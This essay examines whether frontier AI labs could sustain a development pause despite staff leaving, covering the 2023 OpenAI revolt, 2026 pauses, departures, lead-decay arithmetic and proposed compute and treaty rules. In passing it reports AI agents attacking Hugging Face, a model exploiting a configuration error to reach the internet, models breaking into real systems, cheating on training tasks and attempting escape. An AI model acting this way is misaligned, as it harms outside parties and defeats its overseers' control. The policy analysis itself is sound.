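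The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave a country, but it is weakly enforced in China and the United States, where it matters most. China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people couldn't rely on it directly in American courts. An American researcher challenging a travel ban would therefore have to use the Constitution, while a Chinese researcher would have very little legal basis for a challenge.

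### What companies and states can each do

| Aim | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Keep methods secret | Confidentiality agreements and lawsuits | Prison for revealing classified information, which doesn't include most private AI research |
| Limit who learns them | Vetting, closed offices and monitoring | Clearances, and export licences for foreign staff |
| Stop staff from continuing the work at a domestic rival | Noncompetes, but not in California | A ban that covers every employer in the country |
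| Stop staff from continuing it abroad | Very little in the United States; DeepSeek's owner reportedly held passports | US: limits on helping foreign labs, and passport powers in rare cases. China: travel approval and exit bans |
| Persuade staff to stay | Stock, bonuses and other research | Grants and residence permits |

A government could use any of these powers to speed up AI rather than pause it. According to The Straits Times, China's travel restrictions are meant to protect the country's technology and help it catch up with the United States.

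In its June memorandum, the American government promises to speed up the development and use of AI for national security and to give military and intelligence staff the most advanced models "without delay". It also orders officials to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who could help when needed. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, wants companies to report dangerous incidents but also said the government was "not holding people back", as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports.

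A state racing to build a technology can hold researchers and get useful work from them. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed one of the country's best wartime bombers in a prison workshop. The American atomic bomb project used much gentler methods, and its purpose changed while the scientists were working on it. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't, the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos. Security officials questioned his loyalty but let him go, and nearly all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

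## What staff did when AI companies faced restraint in 2023 and 2026

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board gave in within days. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own research for days or weeks, and most of their researchers kept working. Both events are only rough tests of how staff would respond to a long pause, but there are no closer ones.

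### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, so investors had no vote on the dismissal, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

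By Monday, Microsoft had said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. OpenAI's employees then published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories warned that they might follow him to Microsoft, which had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board.

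Microsoft's offer removed most of the usual obstacles to leaving. Staff didn't have to find jobs or raise money, they could expect to move with their colleagues, and a Microsoft executive said publicly that the company would match their pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's compute and held a licence to its technology, so the team could have resumed much of its work quickly. In the stay-or-leave inequality, the offer raised O and cut C almost to zero for the whole company at once, which few outside labs could do during a pause.

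Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and his return saved it. Moving to Microsoft might have left staff with OpenAI shares worth very little, so they were better off if the threat worked and they never had to leave. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. The signatures are good evidence of what staff wanted from the board, but they don't show how many people would have left.

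The board's reasons for dismissing Altman are disputed, although people sometimes describe the crisis as a victory of speed over caution. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in 2024 that he had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. On either account, the directors had not ordered anyone to stop a training run. The crisis showed that staff could overturn a board's choice of chief executive, but it did not show whether they would leave over cancelled work.

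Jakub Pachocki was one of three researchers who resigned from OpenAI on the Friday in November 2023 when the board fired Sam Altman. He returned with Altman and later became the company's chief scientist, but in 2026 he argued publicly for slowing down.

Most of OpenAI's senior managers also sided with the staff in 2023. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed the letter. If managers choose a pause, employees who dislike it have no popular boss to follow to another company. A board or government that forced a pause on unwilling managers could face a revolt much more like the one in 2023.

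### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research jobs where they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

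TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said when the slowdown began. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer than the two weeks. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). (Astra was the company's next flagship model.)

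OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October.

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The most extensive came in April, when the company froze all changes to its RL training environments because staff were producing new ones faster than anyone could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that a model could cheat on. In the summer, after learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused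 its higher-risk training environments.

| Company and time | What it stopped | For how long | What staff did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Tested, repaired and recertified the environments |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Secured research systems and extended monitoring |
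| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Start date not public | Ran smaller training jobs and safety tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the RL environments, some of which stayed closed | Built a system to detect and block escape attempts |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Set AI agents to look for ways out, then fixed the flaws they found |

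Researchers evidently still had plenty to do during these pauses, even if they had lost access to a large run. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher hit a record in mid-August, when the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI said its median researcher was by then using more than $600 of computing a day to run coding agents. The count doesn't measure how big or useful the experiments were, and OpenAI admitted that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", as quoted by Forkast.

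Anthropic also showed that a lab can reassign staff. In the spring it assigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes these transfers alongside the later pauses, but Anthropic says they happened before the July incidents.

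These transfers partly answer the doubt, raised in response to the 2023 LessWrong post, about whether a large company could reassign its workforce quickly. Still, 150 people are less than 3% of the staff Anthropic had by September. Security work may also be closer to a product engineer's usual job than to that of a researcher who joined to train the next model, and everyone knew the transfers were temporary.

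### Who left and what they said

Several well-known people left frontier labs between August and October. The table leaves out the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

| Person and former job | When they left | Destination | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Metz, OpenAI researcher | August | Meta | None public |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind safety researcher | August | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems | Danger from self-improving AI |
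| Shaya Zarkesh, head of a research infrastructure team at Anthropic | About the end of August | None announced | No longer sure that Anthropic made the world better |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic training researcher | 8 September | Plans to join a nonprofit | Both his employers were racing towards self-improving AI |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind safety researcher | Announced 14 September | Helping more people work on catastrophic AI risks | Fear that AI could kill everyone |
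| Anthony Morris, creator of the desktop version of Claude Code | 23 October | None reported | None reported |
| Thariq Shihipar, Claude Code engineer | Announced 24 October | A break, then something new | Wanted a rest |
| Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code | 30 October | OpenAI | None given |

Luke Metz's move from OpenAI to Meta is the closest match to the kind of departure that could undermine a pause. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported the move on 24 August, four days before OpenAI restarted its largest run. But Metz had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines only in January, and Meta was recruiting heavily, so he might well have left without a pause.

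The three departures from Claude Code are even weaker evidence. Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026) reports that Wu explained in detail what she admired about OpenAI, including its more than a billion users, but gave no reason in her farewell message for leaving Anthropic. She built products rather than training models, and she joined OpenAI after it had itself paused twice since July.

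Coxon and Zarkesh had both worked on making models more capable, and left because they thought their employer was moving too fast. Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He gave up unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), but kept a stake in OpenAI that he has since promised to donate. His resignation post, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He published it eight days after Anthropic disclosed its pauses, which evidently hadn't persuaded him to stay.

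Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024 to do RL research. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that the company's belief in its own good intentions made it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. He was disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind. He also notes that few people leave the company.

The two DeepMind researchers didn't work for either of the pausing companies, but their choices show what some safety researchers want. According to DNA India (2026), Engels enjoyed his job at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before he went to METR. Chughtai called on AI companies to slow down and coordinate.

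No departing capability researcher has publicly named a slowdown as a reason for leaving. This is only weak evidence that the pauses drove few people out, because researchers who leave for better pay or bigger training runs have little reason to say so. Complaining that an employer is too careful would be especially awkward weeks after its models had attacked another company. People who resign to warn the public have a strong reason to explain why they left, so public statements will overrepresent people who left because they were worried.

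OpenAI also lost several people responsible for safety and ethics around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. He may be right, since the people who explained their departures mostly wanted more restraint. But such resignations also happened months before the summer's pauses. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reports that safety researchers resigned publicly from OpenAI and Anthropic in February.

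### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October, the day OpenAI restarted training, news broke that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

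The three gave their accounts on 8 October. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. He said a manager told him the company was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

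Wang said that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. The researchers wrote that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but the company didn't say what they were about. A research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping outside auditors at the company. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without evidence OpenAI has not released.

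Nobody joined a competitor as a result of these dismissals, so they don't show that pauses cause companies to lose staff to rivals. They are more relevant to whether staff can restrain a company from within. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, employees will find it harder to object when a company ends a pause too early, and outside auditors will learn less from them.

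### What the pacing letter shows about staff

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development, had more than 1,100 signatures at its launch and later reached 1,386, according to a post by Wang in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang guessed that the signatories were about 8–10% of all frontier lab staff, which implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

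More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter to bring back Altman, while perhaps 10% of frontier lab staff signed the one on pacing. The first letter protected a share sale and most of the company's managers supported it, whereas the second asked for something that could reduce the value of its signatories' stock. The comparison is partly unfair because it is much easier to organise staff around a crisis at one company than around a policy request across an industry.

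Staff who didn't sign may oppose a slowdown, but they may also distrust the government, dislike public letters, fear for their careers or have never considered the question. Wang's estimate also doesn't separate researchers who train models from safety researchers or sales staff. The signatories include some of Anthropic's senior leaders, so support wasn't limited to junior employees. The letter shows that a substantial minority of staff wants a coordinated slowdown, but it reveals little about the capability researchers a rival would most like to hire.

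Even if most researchers supported a pause, a lab could still lose a damaging number of them. If a lab had 1,000 researchers and 95% stayed through a pause, the 50 who left would be more people than Discovery Loop employed after four months.

### What short pauses can show about a long one

The 2026 pauses show that interrupting frontier training doesn't always set off a staff revolt like the one in 2023. A sudden loss of a tenth of OpenAI's researchers would have been hard to hide. There was also no visible rush from OpenAI to Anthropic, even though OpenAI's staff had reason to think Anthropic hadn't paused. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and it didn't disclose its own halted training until the end of August.

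A smaller effect would have been almost impossible to see. The rough estimate from Zeki's data is about 21 departures a year for every 100 technical staff at OpenAI, or about eight per 1,000 in any two weeks. If the pause had doubled that, another eight people would have left, and the press might have noticed one or two. Some staff may also have decided to leave in August but taken months to find a new job.

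If a pause drove out an extra 2% of the remaining researchers each month, the lab would lose about 1% in two weeks but more than a fifth in a year, on top of its normal turnover. The rate might rise as people give up hope of an early restart, or fall once those keenest to leave have gone.

The pauses were also a weak test of whether researchers would leave for money, because those who stayed kept very valuable stock. According to The Standard, investors valued OpenAI at a reported $1.25 trillion in November and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public. The stock might not stay as valuable if one company stopped alone for a year.

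Staff had also just seen why their employers were worried. The founder Dan Shipper told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that lab researchers were seriously concerned because the problem seemed more widespread than they had first thought. Staff can more easily accept two weeks of repairs after an actual attack than a year without large training runs because of something that might happen. As the memory of the attack faded, managers would need other evidence to persuade staff that the pause was still worthwhile.

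Anthropic may soon provide a slightly better test. On 2 December Amodei announced several measures to slow development of the company's next model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. Outsiders can watch how investors react because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, but departures will remain much harder to count.

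## What a pause would need in order to survive departures

Once an outside lab overtakes the paused companies, their pause no longer holds back the most advanced AI. How long they can safely pause depends on their initial lead and how quickly the outside lab catches up. Simple arithmetic shows how much departures could matter and which remedies would help most. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much departing staff contribute to outside labs.

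### How fast a lead runs out

Suppose the paused companies start 7 months ahead of the best outside lab, and the lab gains half a month on them every month. The lead would last 14 months. If some of the companies' researchers join that lab on the first day, their knowledge might save it 3 months of work and their labour might raise its gain to 0.6 months per month. The lead would then last (7 − 3) / 0.6, or about 6.7 months. If a compute limit on all developers cut the gain to 0.2 months per month, the lead would last 20 months even with the same departures.

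The general formula is

**T = (L − K) / G**

T is how long the lead lasts, L is the lead at the start, K is the work that departing staff's knowledge saves the outside lab, and G is how much that lab gains on the paused companies each month. G is the outside lab's speed minus the paused companies' speed. If the outside lab works at 0.8 of the frontier's pace before the pause and the paused companies still work at 0.3, G is 0.5. A complete stop would raise G to 0.8, so the lead runs out sooner under a stricter pause.

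A gain of 0.5 is plausible. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, puts the US lead over China at about 4–8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Dividing the lead by the catch-up time gives a gain of 0.33 to 0.67. A spin-out in California might gain faster than China, since it could hire departing staff more easily and rent better chips.

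| Illustrative case | Lead at the start (months) | Knowledge leavers bring (months) | Monthly gain | Lead lasts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Departures | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Leavers bring knowledge but add no speed | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Leavers add speed but bring no knowledge | 7 | 0 | 0.6 | 11.7 |
| Departures, shorter lead | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Departures, longer lead | 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 11.7 |
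| Departures, half the knowledge | 7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| Departures, half the gain | 7 | 3 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| Departures and a compute limit | 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Compute limit, nobody leaves | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 35 |

With these inputs, leavers' knowledge alone shortens the pause by 6 months, compared with 2.3 months for their later work alone. Their knowledge does more damage when the lead is short, because knowledge worth 3 months uses up most of a 4-month lead on the first day.

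In the case with departures, the pause would last 17.5% longer with a 10% longer lead, 11% longer with a 10% lower gain, and 7.5% longer with 10% less knowledge. Nobody can lengthen the lead once the pause has begun, but a rule could cut the gain by half or more, so the gain is the most important input that anyone can still change. If the gain fell to zero, the lead would last indefinitely.

Keeping staff and limiting compute also reinforce each other. Each month of knowledge that stays in the company lengthens the pause by 1.7 months at a gain of 0.6, and by 5 months at a gain of 0.2.

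If the same researchers stay for six months and then leave, the lab catches up about 7.7 months into the pause, only a month later than if they had left on the first day. By the time they leave, the lead has already shrunk to 4 months, and their knowledge cuts it to 1. After the eighth month, the lead is no more than the 3 months that leavers could supply, so each extra month they stay extends the pause by a full month. A retention bonus should therefore last as long as the pause. If the companies planned to stop for only six months, they would restart 4 months ahead if everyone stayed to the end, but less than two weeks ahead if the researchers left on the first day.

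The formula unrealistically assumes a steady gain. An outside lab may slow down once it has no better model to copy, or speed up if AI takes over more of its research. The 0.2 is a guess about how much a compute limit would achieve. If good researchers can make up for missing chips, the limit might cut the gain only to 0.4, and the lead would last 10 months.

### What companies can do to keep staff

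A company can reduce K, and the part of G that departing staff add, by persuading people to stay. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends starting with early notice. A company could run an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on whether a pause will happen within a given period, and warn everyone if a pause looks likely within the next year.

Advance notice would make a pause less of a shock, but it would also give employees time to find another job before the pause began. Giving notice is harder for a publicly traded company, because a forecast that it would soon stop frontier work would probably count as inside information, and employees who knew about it might not be allowed to sell their shares.

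The post's author also wants companies to keep an updated restructuring plan, so that fewer people are left without a role. One commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if the company pauses, but admitted that this is hard to plan because the work a company needs depends on why it paused. Another commenter thought that a lab already devoting tens of percent of its resources to safety could absorb the rest of its staff into that work, while a lab with a tiny safety team probably couldn't.

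A job at a paused company is more attractive if it comes with compute. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring frontier companies to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. For OpenAI, that would have been about 425,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough for very ambitious experiments. But safety research often turns up ways to make models more capable, so staff could keep learning things that a rival would pay for. Publishing the results would make those discoveries less valuable to anyone who left, but would also give them to every outside lab.

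Paid leave suits people who don't want a different job. The post proposes offering unhappy employees time off for the whole pause, even if it lasted several years. Paying 500 researchers $500,000 a year would cost $500 million over two years, about 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Salary alone wouldn't retain someone with a much bigger outside offer, so their stock would have to keep vesting too. People on leave would also have plenty of time to plan their own company. One commenter called it "ultimately defeatist" to spend a lab's savings paying people not to advance AI while the lab loses its lead.

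Another commenter wanted labs to pay people mainly in money that would keep its value if capability work stopped. In the earlier example, a pause cut a researcher's unvested equity from $10 million to $6 million while a rival offered $9 million. If half of the $10 million had been cash due in later instalments, the package would still have been worth $8 million, which is $1 million less than the rival's offer instead of $3 million less.

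A third suggestion was to buy back employees' shares. Buying vested shares could backfire, since it would give staff cash to live on while they started a lab, though it would at least make them less eager to end a pause to rescue the share price. Exchanging unvested stock for deferred cash would do more to keep staff, but doing this for half of Anthropic's roughly $48 billion of unvested options would leave the company owing about $24 billion.

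A company could instead promise to make up any loss a pause caused. If the shares fell by 40%, covering all of those options would cost about $19 billion. The company would owe this money when it was least able to pay, so it might have to limit the promise to the few hundred researchers whom rivals most wanted.

Suppose these measures persuaded half of the likely leavers to stay. The outside lab's gain might fall from 0.6 to 0.55. The value of the leavers' knowledge might fall only from 3 months to 2.5, because those who still left would know much of what the others know. The lead would then last 8.2 months instead of 6.7. Even if everyone stayed, it would last only 14 months, because the outside lab would still make progress on its own.

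### How Anthropic's plans for a pause changed

The September 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to managing its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. During the pause, Anthropic would work on security and other safeguards, and its partners would keep access to existing models. The commitment didn't mention staff pay, but a company with money set aside could have afforded retention bonuses.

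GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic had also committed to stop developing and deploying models if it reached the next capability level without adequate safeguards. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses in training, which is a modest form of the notice that the LessWrong post recommends.

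The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no promise about finances. Anthropic's commitment to delay development now depends on its competitors. In one case, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

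Anthropic also promises that if every competitor that has such models, or is close to having them, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay if needed to match their safety. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The policy's exception for a lost lead makes departures more damaging to a pause. Suppose Anthropic started 7 months ahead and considered a lead of less than 2 months insignificant. If nobody left, its lead would take 10 months to shrink to 2 months. With the departures in the illustrative example, it would take 3.3 months. The exception is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it lets an outside lab shorten Anthropic's pause by hiring away its staff.

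### Rules that would cover new labs

A company can't slow down a competitor's research, and antitrust law makes it risky to ask competitors not to hire its staff. Only rules that also apply to outside labs can reliably reduce those labs' share of G. The most obvious such rule is a limit on compute.

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government regulate its frontier companies. The simplest option is a temporary stop, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A looser version would require them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access would check how the companies used their chips.

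The AI Futures Project proposes no separate rule for new companies, which could leave a large gap. Five percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be 85,000 H100s. At the prices used earlier, a new lab could rent that many for about $1.1–2.2 billion a year. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion. If regulators didn't count it as a frontier company, it could legally use more compute for capability research than OpenAI.

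Another proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow automated research most when models were improving fastest. The rule could also cover a new lab, even one that rented a model from someone else, but auditors would have to see how the lab used the model. The group prefers a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company. The group lists human AI researchers as one possible target of regulation but proposes no rule for them.

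A treaty could go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and let anyone carry out smaller runs freely.

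The same strict limits would apply to new labs and incumbents. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would pass the lower limit in about 18 days but take about five years to reach the upper one.

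A small group of former staff could still look for better methods with sixteen chips, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed only eight H100s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months someone could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit. A fixed compute threshold would reduce the outside lab's gain at first and then gradually stop working.

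Approval for medium-sized runs is the part of the treaty most like a licence. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. A founder who left a frontier lab with a secret technique couldn't use it in one of these runs without revealing it. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research.

MIRI's treaty would also restrict the research itself, including work on better training methods and anything that made cheating harder to detect. This measure would apply most directly to researchers who change jobs, because it would make the same work illegal at every employer in the participating countries. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Researchers could still build specialised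 systems, such as self-driving cars.

In the illustrative model, a research ban would reduce K by making it illegal to use a leaver's secrets, and reduce G by stopping the search for new ones. It is also the most intrusive remedy. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. It suggests narrow laws, more transparency and shared international control as safeguards. American courts might still strike down limits on what researchers may tell one another.

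The treaty couldn't bind people in countries that refused to join, and exit bans are hard to justify under human rights law. The coalition would restrict those countries' access to chips and could impose sanctions or take stronger action against a dangerous project. The paper estimates that a US-only pause might buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement with China but without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

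The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a less drastic international deal, Plan A, through a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would continue to make progress, but slowly and under outside scrutiny. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put all of the chips in data centres that both sides could audit. A new lab would therefore have to do its large-scale work where inspectors could see it.

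Plan A takes the opposite approach to researchers' knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Departing researchers would then have few secrets to sell, but only because every outside lab could already read what they knew. In the illustrative model, the outside lab would gain the 3 months of knowledge without hiring anyone.

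Total openness about research makes sense only if the rules also stop outside labs from using the published research. Openness would make secret research less profitable, since competitors would share the benefits. The AI Futures Project is more cautious about the United States adopting it alone, and recommends publishing only safety research during a domestic slowdown.

### Whether these rules would protect incumbents

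Smaller companies worry that a slowdown would make the leaders' advantage permanent. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission member, told NPR that challengers locked out of a market must sell to an incumbent or close. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, recommended scepticism when a company asks for regulation "in a way that protects its market position". In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result.

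The objection is strongest against a private agreement. If the leading companies set the terms, they have an obvious reason to choose ones that hurt challengers. A government rule would be harder to attack as a secret deal, though incumbents would still lobby over the details. The AI Futures Project argues that limits on compute are harder to misuse than judgments about risk, because a government can't easily apply them to only the companies it dislikes.

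MIRI's treaty would entrench incumbents more than most such proposals. Companies could keep selling existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. A start-up with a better product idea might have to rent its competitor's model forever. Scher and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but they do respond to a related fear that their plan would help authoritarians. They argue that if the race continues, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon.

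Exempting smaller firms is a more practical response. In a footnote to its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that rules about who must prove their systems are safe avoid burdening smaller developers with unnecessary compliance work. IFP wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies, which is a reason not to exempt everyone outside today's leading labs. If an exemption lasted until a challenger had caught up, exempt firms would be an ideal destination for departing researchers.

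Smaller firms therefore want G, the rate at which they gain on the leaders, to be as high as possible, while supporters of a pause want it to be zero so that the pause lasts longer. A shared ceiling on capability could partly satisfy both. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or the world. If the ceiling were the level the leaders had already reached, other labs could catch up but would have to stop there too, so the pause could continue after the lead reached zero.

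David Bellamy's institute, which he estimates is six months behind the leaders, could catch up under such a ceiling. The incumbents would still have an advantage, because they would keep their customers, their brands and most of the chips. But challengers could compete on price and reliability instead of being stuck with a worse model. Regulators would need to know which labs were getting close to the ceiling and test their models as they approached it.

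A pause could include monitoring of any lab whose compute exceeds a threshold. Renting 10,000 H100s costs about $130–260 million a year, so a threshold of 10,000 H100s would exempt most start-ups. Mirendil, which has raised $200 million, could barely reach it even if it spent all its money on chips. Reflection AI, whose compute lease costs $150 million a month, would almost certainly be above it.
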